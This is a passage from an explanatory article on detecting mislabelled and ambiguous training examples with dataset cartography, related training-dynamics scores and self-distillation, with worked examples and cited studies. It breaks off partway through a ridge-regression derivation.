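# Finding mislabelled and ambiguous training examples with dataset cartography and self-distillation

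## Wrong labels, ambiguous items and the order in which a network learns them

Most machine learning systems that sort items into categories learn from a labelled dataset, which pairs each item (a photograph, a sentence, a recording) with a category. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match those categories. The category paired with an item is its given label. Some given labels are wrong, and some items are ambiguous, meaning that careful people label them differently. Researchers use two inexpensive methods to look for such items after annotation. Dataset cartography records how a model's predictions on each training example change during training, and self-distillation retrains a model on its own predictions. Both methods rely on the fact that a neural network usually fits patterns shared by many examples before it fits individual exceptions.

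### Errors, disagreements and hard cases

Experts give the most reliable labels, but they are slow and expensive. Dataset builders therefore often pay crowd workers, who do small tasks on online platforms, or have a language model write the labels. Even expert labels contain mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues trace these to subjective tasks, thin guidelines and tired or inattentive annotators. Sometimes the label hardly depends on the item. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that this is typical of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Its labels typically come from the search queries that retrieved the photographs. One of their examples, labelled "pier", shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

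That photograph has an annotation error, meaning that somebody assigned the label for an invalid reason, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread instruction. Label noise is the share and pattern of wrong labels in a dataset.

Human label variation, unlike labelling error, occurs when annotators choose different labels for good reasons. The term comes from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Such variation is common in natural language inference, where the annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or left open (neutral). In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain their choices. Two annotators gave valid but different labels to an item in which the speaker is sick of winter and the hypothesis reads "I'm so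 sick of summer." One chose contradiction because the speaker complains about winter, not summer. The other chose neutral because the same person may also complain of summer's heat.

A correctly labelled item can also be rare or difficult. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe a picture labelled "airplane" that shows the view from the cockpit over the runway. Their error-finding program flagged the label as a possible error, but human reviewers kept it. Deleting the picture would remove one of the few examples from which a model could learn that view.

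An item can be both ambiguous and mislabelled. In a dataset they had built to study valid disagreement, Jiang and colleagues found six responses, on three items, whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. To separate errors from valid disagreement, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators label 500 inference items with a reason for each label, then had the same annotators review the labels and reasons at least a month later. A label counts as an error if the annotators who chose it now reject every reason they gave for it. On one item, all four had chosen contradiction and one had also chosen entailment. That annotator rejected the entailment label in the review, so it counts as an error. If two different labels pass the review, both count as valid.

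### How many labels are wrong

In the best-known estimate, from 2021, Northcutt and colleagues put the average label error rate in ten widely used test sets (data held back to measure finished models) at 3.3% or more. The rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. A program first flagged suspect labels by comparing the given labels with the predictions of models that had not trained on those items. Five crowd workers then reviewed each suspect, or a sample of the suspects in the largest sets, and a label counted as wrong when fewer than three of them agreed with it. Nobody checked the items that the program did not flag, so the figure is a lower bound.

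ImageNet shows how much that matters. The 2021 search confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images, about 6%. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators check all 50,000 and found about 12% of the given labels wrong, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have several valid labels. This count is not final either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these annotations with an older human relabelling of the same images, and the two agree on whether the given label is right for only 86% of them.

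Error rates in text datasets vary more. Nahum and colleagues took samples of 160 items from four datasets on factual consistency and found error rates between 6% and 21%. The highest recent figures come from two logic datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, in which the label is a translation of an English sentence into a logical formula. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers with training in logic check 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items. The reviewers judged 42.5% and 42% of the formulas wrong. They separately counted ambiguous sentences, which allow more than one defensible formula, and found 17.8% in FOLIO and 51% in MALLS. There are many more ways to get a formula wrong than a choice among a few classes, so these numbers do not compare directly with the 3.3%. FOLIO also has a three-way label for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the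 reviewers corrected 8.4% of those labels.

Some errors are missing labels. In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four such datasets and found that missing boxes were the main problem. Re-annotation raised the number of objects in the widely used COCO set by 40%. Wrong class names affected under 1% of the objects in three of the four datasets. Cartography and self-distillation, when applied only to the given labels, give no score to an object without one, so they would miss most of these errors.

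### Patterns first, memorisation later

For each item a classifier outputs a predicted probability for every class, and these add up to 1. Training measures how far the prediction is from the given label by means of a loss. The usual one, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the given label:

loss = −ln(p)

If the model assigns the given label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training program takes the examples in small batches, computes the average loss of each batch, and shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) a little in the direction that reduces that loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

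Suppose a training set has 6,000 pictures of the digit 7, one of which is mislabelled "1". Almost every batch contains correctly labelled sevens, and the weight changes that lower their loss also raise the probability of "7" for the mislabelled picture, because it looks like them. Early in training the network therefore predicts 7 for that picture, and its loss stays high. As the network gets the other sevens right, their losses approach zero and they affect the weights less and less, while the mislabelled picture's loss is still large. A big enough network eventually outputs 1 for that picture and still outputs 7 for the others. Fitting one example's given label in this way, without learning a pattern that carries over to other examples, is called memorisation.

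Other researchers had just shown that networks can fit entirely random labels when Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) ran the classic experiments on whether networks also learn real data by memorizing it. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, they trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points. On real data, it got many of the same examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, while on random data the examples differed much less in how often it got them right. In a second experiment, they gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network reached high accuracy on its own training set, then fell, because the network learned the general patterns first and fitted the random labels later.

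Baygorrea and Gomes followed the same process epoch by epoch in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (November 2026). They replaced a fixed share of the MNIST labels with random wrong digits and trained a small network for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise level.

| Share of labels replaced | Wrongly labelled items for which the network predicts the true digit at epoch 5 | Epoch at which it has memorised 10% / 50% / 90% of the wrong labels | Test accuracy, best epoch and last epoch |
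|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 11 / 18 / 44 | 97.3%, 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 12 / 20 / 45 | 96.5%, 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 12 / 21 / 50 | 94.8%, 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 10 / 23 / 72 | 86.3%, 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels at any noise level, but by epoch 200 it had memorised 96% to 98% of them. The finished model's predictions therefore conflicted with very few of the wrong labels, even though nearly all of them had conflicted a few epochs into training.

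Language models follow the same course in at least some tasks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes one trained on arithmetic with some false answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. The paper reports that by training step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum on close to 100% of these corrupted items, although it had never seen those sums as labels. Only after that did it begin to reproduce the false answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work in which BERT, an older language model, went through three phases of fitting, settling and memorisation when trained further on noisy data.

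Networks do not always learn right labels before wrong ones, which affects how far the two methods can be trusted. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around at 113) with some answers deliberately wrong, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly earlier than the right ones. They saw a similar early order on MNIST. Their networks trained on the full batch, using all examples for every weight change, and they suggest that each wrong label can then pull on the weights more strongly than each right one. An epoch of full-batch training makes one weight change, whereas an epoch in Baygorrea and Gomes's runs made about 235. The reversal may therefore occur in a period of training that an epoch-by-epoch record hardly covers, but the usual order cannot be assumed when the training set-up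 is unusual.

Patterned noise is probably the more serious exception in practice. Baygorrea and Gomes moved every wrong label to the next class, so that each corrupted 3 became a 4. A statistic that had peaked before memorisation at low levels of random noise then peaked within the first two epochs. If annotators regularly confuse one class with another, many examples share the same mistake, and a network can learn it early along with the correct patterns. Real label noise is often patterned in this way. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors in their ten test sets were mostly systematic mislabelling, and Volkov and colleagues found an ImageNet sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost identical to a non-specialist.

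Researchers have drawn a working rule from the usual order. *ChronoSelect* (2025), one of many training methods that rely on it, states it as the small-loss hypothesis, which holds that an example whose loss stays small throughout training very probably has a correct label. A high loss does not show that a label is wrong, because a cockpit view of an airplane also has a high loss for a long time, and the sentence about winter and summer may too.

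In Guo's study, 61% of the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a different answer could also be valid. A further 11% had a correct label and showed one kind of object, which every classifier misidentified. Ranking the images by the classifiers' average probability for the given label worked about as well: 58% of the lowest-ranked images, in a list of the same length, had wrong labels. It is therefore better to have a person check low-scoring items than to delete them automatically.

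### Scoring a list of suspects

A post-processing check runs on a finished dataset. A program scores each label by how likely it is to be wrong and sorts the labels by that score. People then re-examine them, starting with those most likely to be wrong, until their time or budget runs out. Three measures describe how good the sorted list is.

Suppose the check ranks ten labels, three of them wrong, and puts the wrong ones in positions 1, 3 and 6. A reviewer who has time for the top five finds two errors. Precision is the share of the examined labels that are wrong, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Recall is the share of all the wrong labels that the reviewer finds, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. Reading further down the list raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises the whole list without a fixed stopping point. It is the mean of the precision at the position of each wrong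 label (1/1, 2/3 and 3/6), which is 0.72 here. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking with the errors in the last three places scores 0.22.

A random ranking of a long list has an average precision close to the error rate, so average precision is hard to interpret without knowing how common errors are. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' test, 129 of the 878 labels count as errors, so a random ranking would score about 0.15. They also report precision and recall for the top 100 labels, where even a perfect ranking would find only 100 of the 129 errors, a recall of 78%.

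Reviewers in the 2021 audit confirmed 51% of the suspected label errors on average, a precision that ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. The audit's recall was unknown at the time. If Volkov and colleagues are right that about 6,000 ImageNet labels are wrong, the 2,916 confirmed in 2021 were at most about half of them.

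## How a data map is built and read

Dataset cartography records a network's predictions throughout training, including those it made before it memorised the wrong labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues introduced the method in *Dataset Cartography* (2020) and applied it to four English-language datasets. They wanted to know what different examples contribute to a model, and finding wrong labels was one of several uses they tried.

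### The procedure

The user trains a classifier on the whole dataset in the ordinary way. After each epoch, a program runs the current model over every training example and saves the probability that the model gives to the given label. If training lasts E epochs, each example ends up with E probabilities, p1 to pE. Three statistics summarise them:

confidence: m = (p1 + p2 + … + pE) / E

variability: s = √( [(p1 − m)² + (p2 − m)² + … + (pE − m)²] / E )

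correctness: c = (number of epochs in which the model's top choice is the given label) / E

Confidence is the mean of the saved probabilities and variability is their standard deviation. Confidence measures the probability of the given label, not how sure the model is of its own prediction. If a model gives 0.99 to "cat" in every epoch and the given label is "dog", the example's confidence is at most 0.01. Correctness is coarser than the other two measures. With five epochs it can take only six values, so thousands of examples tie.

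A data map plots each example as a point, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. The point's colour usually shows the example's correctness.

Swayamdipta and colleagues made their maps with RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They trained it further on each of four datasets for five or six epochs. SNLI (about 549,000 sentence pairs) and MultiNLI (about 393,000) are natural language inference datasets. WinoGrande has about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

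The four maps had the same general shape, with three regions. Most examples were in the top left corner, with high confidence and low variability, and the researchers called these easy-to-learn. A smaller group, the hard-to-learn examples, was in the bottom left corner, with low confidence and low variability. The model seldom predicted the given label for these in any epoch. The ambiguous examples were towards the right, with high variability.

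In one hard-to-learn SNLI item, the premise describes pedestrians walking past the Temple Bar and the hypothesis says that the pedestrians are outside. The item is labelled contradiction, but the researchers judged that it should be entailment. The hard-to-learn region was much thinner in WinoGrande than in SNLI, and the researchers suggest this is because WinoGrande's makers had checked its labels rigorously after annotation.

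### Four examples over five epochs

Take a task with two classes and a training run of five epochs. The table shows invented records for four examples.

| Example | Probability of the given label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.958 | 0.032 | 5/5 | easy-to-learn |
| B | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0/5 | hard-to-learn |
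| C | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 3/5 | ambiguous |
| D | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 2/5 | ambiguous |

For D, the five probabilities add up to 2.30, so the mean is 0.46. The differences from the mean are −0.41, −0.36, −0.06, 0.34 and 0.49. Their squares average 0.131, and the square root of that is 0.36.

Suppose that D has a wrong label. For three epochs the model correctly predicted the other class, and then it memorised the given label. D lands in the ambiguous region, further to the right than C, so someone who looked for annotation errors only in the bottom left corner would find B and miss D. B may not be an error, since a correctly labelled but very unusual picture can have the same record. A wrong label can even have A's record if many other examples share the same mistake.

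The map cannot separate C from D by the order of their probabilities, because the mean and standard deviation do not depend on it. D's steady climb, which suggests late memorisation, appears only in the saved record.

Something similar appears in the real maps, where one ambiguous SNLI example pairs a premise about a mother feeding two babies with the hypothesis that she is giving her children carrots. The given label is contradiction, but the researchers judged it neutral because the premise doesn't specify the food. The three regions describe how one model behaved during one training run, not whether the labels are correct. Ranking by confidence alone, lowest first, is somewhat safer for finding label errors. It puts B first and D second, although D is only 0.10 below C.

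### Why the map is a dome

Data maps are shaped like a dome lying on its side, narrow at the top and bottom and wide in the middle. This shape follows from the arithmetic and would appear with any dataset.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself. The mean of the squared probabilities is therefore at most m. The square of the standard deviation equals the mean of the squares minus m², which gives

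s² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m), and so s ≤ √(m(1 − m)).

The maximum variability is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.22 at 0.05 or 0.95, and 0.10 at 0.01. Plotted against confidence, this maximum forms a half-circle of radius 0.5, centred on the point with confidence 0.5 and variability 0.

A point reaches the boundary only if every saved probability is exactly 0 or 1. An example comes close when its probability jumps once from near 0 to near 1 as the model learns it, and the epoch of the jump determines where on the arc it lies. In a six-epoch run, a jump after the first epoch gives a confidence of 0.83 and a variability of 0.37, a jump after the third gives 0.5 and 0.5, and a jump after the fifth gives 0.17 and 0.37.

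The two axes are thus not independent. In any dataset, examples with a variability above 0.45 must have a confidence between 0.28 and 0.72. However, an example with middling confidence can have any variability from 0 up to the ceiling. If a model assigns the given label a probability of 0.5 in every epoch, the point sits at the middle of the left edge, outside the three named regions. Points near that spot were rarer in the QNLI map than in the other three.

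### Choices that move the points

The number of epochs has a large effect on examples like D. Suppose that its probability stays at 0.98 after the fifth epoch.

| Length of the training run | D's confidence | D's variability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 5 epochs | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10 epochs | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 50 epochs | 0.93 | 0.19 |

A wrong label would count as hard-to-learn after two epochs and as ambiguous after five or ten, and it would be close to the easy corner after fifty. In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes with 20% wrong labels, the network had memorised half of the wrong labels by epoch 18 of 200. If the network predicts such a label with near certainty for the remaining 182 epochs, the label's confidence, averaged over all 200 epochs, would be around 0.9. Correct labels that the network learned at once would have only slightly higher confidence.

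Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a run need not reach convergence, the point at which further training changes little. On WinoGrande, variability scores from runs stopped early correlated well with those from full runs. But this correlation covers the whole dataset, most of which is easy and hardly moves on the map, so a few examples memorised late could still move a lot. The researchers also suggest saving the probabilities every few weight updates instead of once per epoch, leaving out the first few saves because training has not yet settled.

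The learning rate, which sets how far the weights shift at each step, probably matters for the same reason. A higher rate can make the model memorise examples some epochs earlier, which would raise D's confidence as a longer run does. Swayamdipta and colleagues chose the rate for each experiment by searching between 0.000005 and 0.00002, so their maps come from a fairly narrow range of rates.

A data map also depends on the model's architecture. "Dataset Cartography" includes a second WinoGrande map made with BERT-large, an older relative of RoBERTa, and four more SNLI maps made with weaker models, one of which ignores word order. All the maps had the dome and the three regions, but with weaker models the points were more spread out and the regions overlapped more. The same example could fall into different regions on two maps, so "hard-to-learn" means hard for the model used to make the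 map.

The 2020 paper gives no numerical borders between regions. To compare them, it ranks all examples by a statistic and takes the top third, so the "ambiguous" set is the third with the highest variability. It learns a confidence cut-off only for the narrower task of detecting errors, using labels flipped on purpose. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compares 13 scores for difficult or faulty examples. It notes that many of the methods also lack an explicit rule for setting a threshold, so it evaluates their rankings instead.

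Cleaning a dataset with a data map requires thresholds between the regions. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, applied cartography to three Russian text datasets and used medians as the thresholds. An example counts as ambiguous if its variability is above the median. Of the rest, those with confidence above the median are easy-to-learn and the others are hard-to-learn. This rule labels about half of any dataset ambiguous. The median confidence is also very high when most examples are easy. If it were 0.97, and the median variability 0.04, example A would count as hard-to-learn even though the model was right about it in all five epochs.

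Shevchenko and Bruches chose which examples to remove by confidence rather than by region. They sorted the examples by confidence and removed everything below the knee point, where the sorted curve bends most sharply. This removed 9.3% of 49,123 forum messages labelled by emotion, 14.5% of 8,524 sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable Russian, and 11.0% of 2,337 inference pairs. The knee point depends on the shape of the curve, not on any knowledge of the errors. Almost any such curve has a sharpest bend, so the rule would also remove examples from a clean dataset.

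They trained for ten epochs to make the maps, because they wanted more saved probabilities for each example, and for only three to make the classifiers they were trying to improve. The extra epochs make the averages steadier but also give the model more time to memorise. They acknowledge that overfitting can inflate the confidence of the suspect examples, a weakness of cartography.

### Repeating the run

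Two training runs on the same data differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on WinoGrande with five random seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices, and found an average correlation between runs of 0.75 or higher for both confidence and variability. They describe the measures as fairly stable. At a correlation of 0.75, the scores from one run account for 56% of the variation in the scores from another (0.75² = 0.56). This is enough to reproduce the overall map, but single examples can still move a lot between runs.

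In 2024, Seedat and colleagues repeated their runs on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared how each score ranked the examples from run to run. Scores based on the model's probabilities during training, including cartography's confidence, were among the most consistent. Scores based on gradients, which are used to update the model's weights, were less consistent.

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, found that the scores of individual examples can change considerably between training runs. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 forty times, for 160 epochs each. Their scores included mean loss over training and mean accuracy over training, which is the same as correctness. To imitate a careful user, they averaged the scores over five runs, did the same with another five, and compared the two rankings. Depending on the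 score, the median change in rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When they split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images changed halves between the two sets of runs. Scores also varied more between runs for difficult examples, which matter most in a search for errors, than for easy ones.

These results are consistent. Repeated rankings can correlate strongly even when most examples change position, because the easy examples have nearly equal scores and a tiny change reorders them. A list of the few hundred lowest-confidence examples is probably steadier than the middle of the ranking, but Kwok and colleagues warn that picking out individual mislabelled examples this way is error-prone. Averaging over more runs helps, though each run takes as much compute as the original training. Kwok and colleagues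 did not score variability, so the WinoGrande figure is still the best evidence on its stability.

Scores on the eight images where models' scores differed most were usually enough to tell which of two network architectures had produced a run.

### Other scores from the same record

Several methods summarise the same saved predictions in different ways. The next table shows the results of some of them for the four examples above, again for a task with two classes.

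| Example | Confidence | Area under the margin | Forgetting events | Mean of p(1 − p) | Mean loss | Loss after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.958 | 3.42 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | −2.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.30 | 0.05 |

The last column shows why it helps to record the loss throughout training. After the fifth epoch, D has a lower loss than C, and the final model's output doesn't reveal that D is mislabelled. But D has the second-highest mean loss, after B.

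Area under the margin uses logits, the raw numbers that a network computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. The appendix to *Dissecting Sample Hardness* gives the formula:

margin in one epoch = logit of the given label − largest logit among the other classes

The score is the average logit margin over all epochs, and a low value is suspicious. Unlike confidence, it depends on the highest-scoring other label. In a three-class task, for example, the given label might get a probability of 0.4. If the other two labels get 0.3 each, the margin is 0.29. If one of them gets 0.6 and the other almost nothing, the margin is −0.41. Confidence is 0.4 in both cases, although only in the second does the model rank another label above the given one. Kwok and colleagues computed the margin from probabilities instead of logits, so scores under this name from different papers may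 not be comparable.

A forgetting event occurs when the model gets an example right at one point in training and wrong at the next. The score is the number of such events. C has one, between the second and third epochs. A, B and D have none, so the score doesn't distinguish between an example that the model always gets right, one that it never gets right and one that it memorises late. Users need a separate rule for examples that the model never learns.

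*Data-IQ* (2022) keeps cartography's confidence and its three groups but replaces the variability with the mean of p(1 − p). The method comes from work on tables of data, such as patient records, and it suits any model that learns in stages, including ensembles of decision trees as well as neural networks. The statistic has a simple relation to the dome:

mean of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − s²

*Data-IQ* uses the mean of p(1 − p), which is the gap between the square of the variability and its maximum for the same mean p. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain set of measurements recover and half do not. A good model settles at a probability of 0.5 for each of them. Their variability is then close to 0, so cartography does not classify them as ambiguous. Their mean of p(1 − p) is 0.25, the highest value possible, so *Data-IQ* classifies them as ambiguous. D has more variability than C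 but a lower mean of p(1 − p), because the model was fairly sure at both the start and the end of training.

Researchers associate the mean of p(1 − p) with uncertainty in the data, which more training would not remove, and variability with uncertainty in the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked the second interpretation using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to see how much its predictions change. On WinoGrande's development set, variability from training had a modest correlation of 0.39 with variability under dropout.

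The choice between these scores may matter less than you would expect given how many there are. Kwok and colleagues found that one common factor explained about 85% of the variation among the scores they compared. Seedat and colleagues found that confidence, the *Data-IQ* score and area under the margin were the best general-purpose choices in their benchmark, and that scores of the same type did not differ significantly. Cartography's variability is a partial exception, since Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear how it relates to the factors they found.

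### Using the whole curve

The scores described so far reduce the record to one or two numbers and lose its order. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the trend instead. For each example, the method tracks the gaps between the probability of the given label and that of each other class. A statistical test checks whether each gap tends to grow, and if all of them do, the method treats the label as probably correct.

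One experiment used a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images. Some correctly labelled dogs were so hard to recognise that their average loss over the first 30 epochs was as high as that of cats labelled "dog". For these hard dogs, the probability of "dog" still rose faster than that of any other class. For the mislabelled cats, the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

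The test has to run early in training. In a two-class task, the probability of D's given label rises in every epoch, so after five epochs the test would classify D as correctly labelled. Pan and colleagues' argument relies on the first stage of training, when the many correct labels dominate the weight changes.

Another option is to compare complete loss curves. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) made groups of 250 images whose type they knew. One group had random labels, another had added visual noise, and others were typical or unusual members of their class. They trained a network on these together with the rest of the data and recorded each image's loss after every epoch. To classify an unknown image, the method finds the 20 known images with the most similar loss curves and takes a vote. If 14 of them have random labels, the image gets a 0.7 probability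 of being that type.

This replaces an arbitrary threshold with a comparison and allows for difficult examples that are not errors. However, its results can only be as good as the known groups. Random labels resemble careless clicking more than systematic confusion between two similar classes. Pan and colleagues raise a related objection to a different method, which trains a separate noise detector on such records. The detector may not work equally well on datasets with other error rates, and adapting it takes additional clean data.

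### Scoring examples the model has not trained on

Memorisation causes the trouble with D, and a model cannot memorise the label of an example that it never trains on. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use this in a score for single examples, pointwise V-information. It measures how much the input helps a given type of model to predict the label. The user trains one model normally and a second one with every input left blank, so that the second can learn only how common each label is. For an example outside the training set,

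usable information = log2(probability of the given label with the input) − log2(probability of the given label without it)

The score is measured in bits. With three equally common labels, the blank-input model gives each a probability of 1/3. If the normal model gives the given label 0.9, the score is 1.43 bits. If it gives 0.05, the score is −2.74 bits, meaning that the model would have done better to ignore the input. On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality, BERT's score for "Cynthia chewed." was −3.5 bits. The sentence was labelled ungrammatical, which the researchers consider wrong because "chew" does not need an object.

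When all labels are equally common, this score ranks examples exactly as the ordinary loss on unseen data would. The subtraction makes scores comparable between datasets, whereas two data maps are hard to compare. Scores on SNLI correlated at more than 0.85 between seeds and more than 0.80 between different language models. On CoLA, where the inputs carry less usable information, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65.

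Ethayarajh and colleagues use the output of one trained model. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, apply cartography's averaging to unseen data, using videos in which each frame is labelled with the step it shows. They train a model on one set of videos and save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each of 200 epochs. They then run every checkpoint on videos the model did not train on and score each frame by its mean loss over the 200 checkpoints. The method does not require training an additional classifier. A reviewer looks at the frames with the highest scores.

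Alwis and colleagues used two datasets. Cholec80 contains 80 recordings of gallbladder operations divided into seven phases. In ten test videos they gave stretches of frames the wrong phase, and in ten others they swapped two neighbouring phases, so that each frame still matched its label but the order was wrong. EgoPER, compiled for research on mistakes in everyday tasks such as preparing food and drinks, shows people doing these tasks, filmed with a head-mounted camera. Alwis and colleagues added labelling errors of their own. They report AUC, the chance (in percent) that a wrong frame scores higher than a correct one. Guessing gives 50.

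| Test | Last checkpoint only | Every tenth checkpoint | Every second checkpoint | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80, wrong phase | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 92.0 |
| Cholec80, phases swapped | 44.6 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 78.5 |
| EgoPER, tea (best task) | 49.1 | 55.5 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| EgoPER, pinwheel sandwich (worst task) | 45.9 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

The average over training beat the finished model in every test, even though the model could not have memorised these labels. This suggests that a record of training is useful for more than catching wrong labels before the model memorises them. Alwis and colleagues think that a finished model may be overconfident and less sensitive to subtle mismatches, whereas a wrong label tends to conflict with the model at many stages of training.

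On EgoPER, the method scored up to 4.2 points above the best earlier method, but on the coffee-making task an earlier method scored half a point higher. The earlier methods detect unusual events in videos, and the researchers had to adapt them to find labelling errors, so the comparison is not a very hard test.

The errors that could be found depended on the type of model. A network that processes one frame at a time scored 98.4 on the wrong phases in Cholec80, better than the 92.0 of a model that also uses the order of the frames. On swapped phases, the single-frame network scored 48.1, no better than guessing, because every frame matched its label. A data map has the same limit. If the model cannot represent the pattern that a wrong label breaks, the label will look normal at every epoch.

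The scores fell only slightly when 20% of the training videos also had errors, from an AUC of 92.0 to 90.4 for wrong phases and from 78.5 to 75.4 for swapped ones. However, all the Cholec80 errors were artificial, and real annotators more often misplace the boundary between two phases by a few seconds. The method also takes more computation and storage than a data map. It needs up to 200 stored copies of the model, and checking a whole dataset means splitting it into parts and training again for each part, so that each video is left out of training once.

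## The mathematics of self-distillation with wrong labels

A data map comes from one ordinary training run, and self-distillation adds a second. The user trains a model, called the teacher, on the given labels and records its prediction for every training item. The user then trains a fresh model of the same architecture, called the student, on those predictions or on a mixture of them and the given labels.

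Researchers developed self-distillation to get better models, and checking labels is a second use. It grew out of knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher to do nearly the same job with less computation. Some students turned out to be more accurate than their teachers, even when the two were the same size. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to improve models that rank search results.

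One possible explanation for the student's improvement is that, when some labels are wrong, the teacher's predictions contain fewer mistakes than the labels it learned from. If so, the predictions could help identify suspect labels, and the size of the improvement could give a rough idea of how noisy the dataset is. Several groups have worked out when this holds, mostly for simple models that allow exact calculation.

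### The student's loss

The teacher's prediction comes in two forms. A soft predicted label is the full set of class probabilities, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. A hard predicted label keeps only the top class, here cat. The student's loss for one item is

ξ × loss(teacher's prediction, student's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × loss(given label, student's prediction)

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the imitation parameter. At ξ = 0 the student trains on the given labels alone, as the teacher did. At ξ = 1 it never sees the given labels and imitates the teacher completely.

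With cross-entropy loss, this amounts to training on one mixed target. Suppose the picture above has the given label "dog":

| Class | Given label | Teacher's soft label | Target at ξ = 0.5 | Target at ξ = 1 | Target at ξ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Practitioners normally keep ξ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the given label has a negative weight, so training pushes the student away from it. The mathematics justifies setting ξ above 1 when the labels are noisy enough.

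### Less variance, more bias

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) calculates the effect of imitation exactly for ridge regression. In this model the label is a number, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the item's features. Training minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, a penalty that keeps the weights close to zero. Each given label equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero and does not depend on the item.

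The error in the learned weights is their squared distance from the true weights, averaged over the random label errors. It is the sum of the squared bias, which would remain if the learned weights were averaged over many sets of random label errors, and the variance, which arises because the learned weights change with the label errors.

The features of any dataset can be rotated into separate directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the data vary along it. One direction with singular value 1 is enough to show the effect. The data then reduce to a single noisy measurement z of the true weight. Let S be the square of the true weight, N the variance of the noise in z, and λ = 1 the ridge penalty. Ridge regression divides z by 1 + λ, so the teacher learns z/2. The full imitator (ξ = 1) is fitted to the teacher's output with the same penalty, so it learns z/4.

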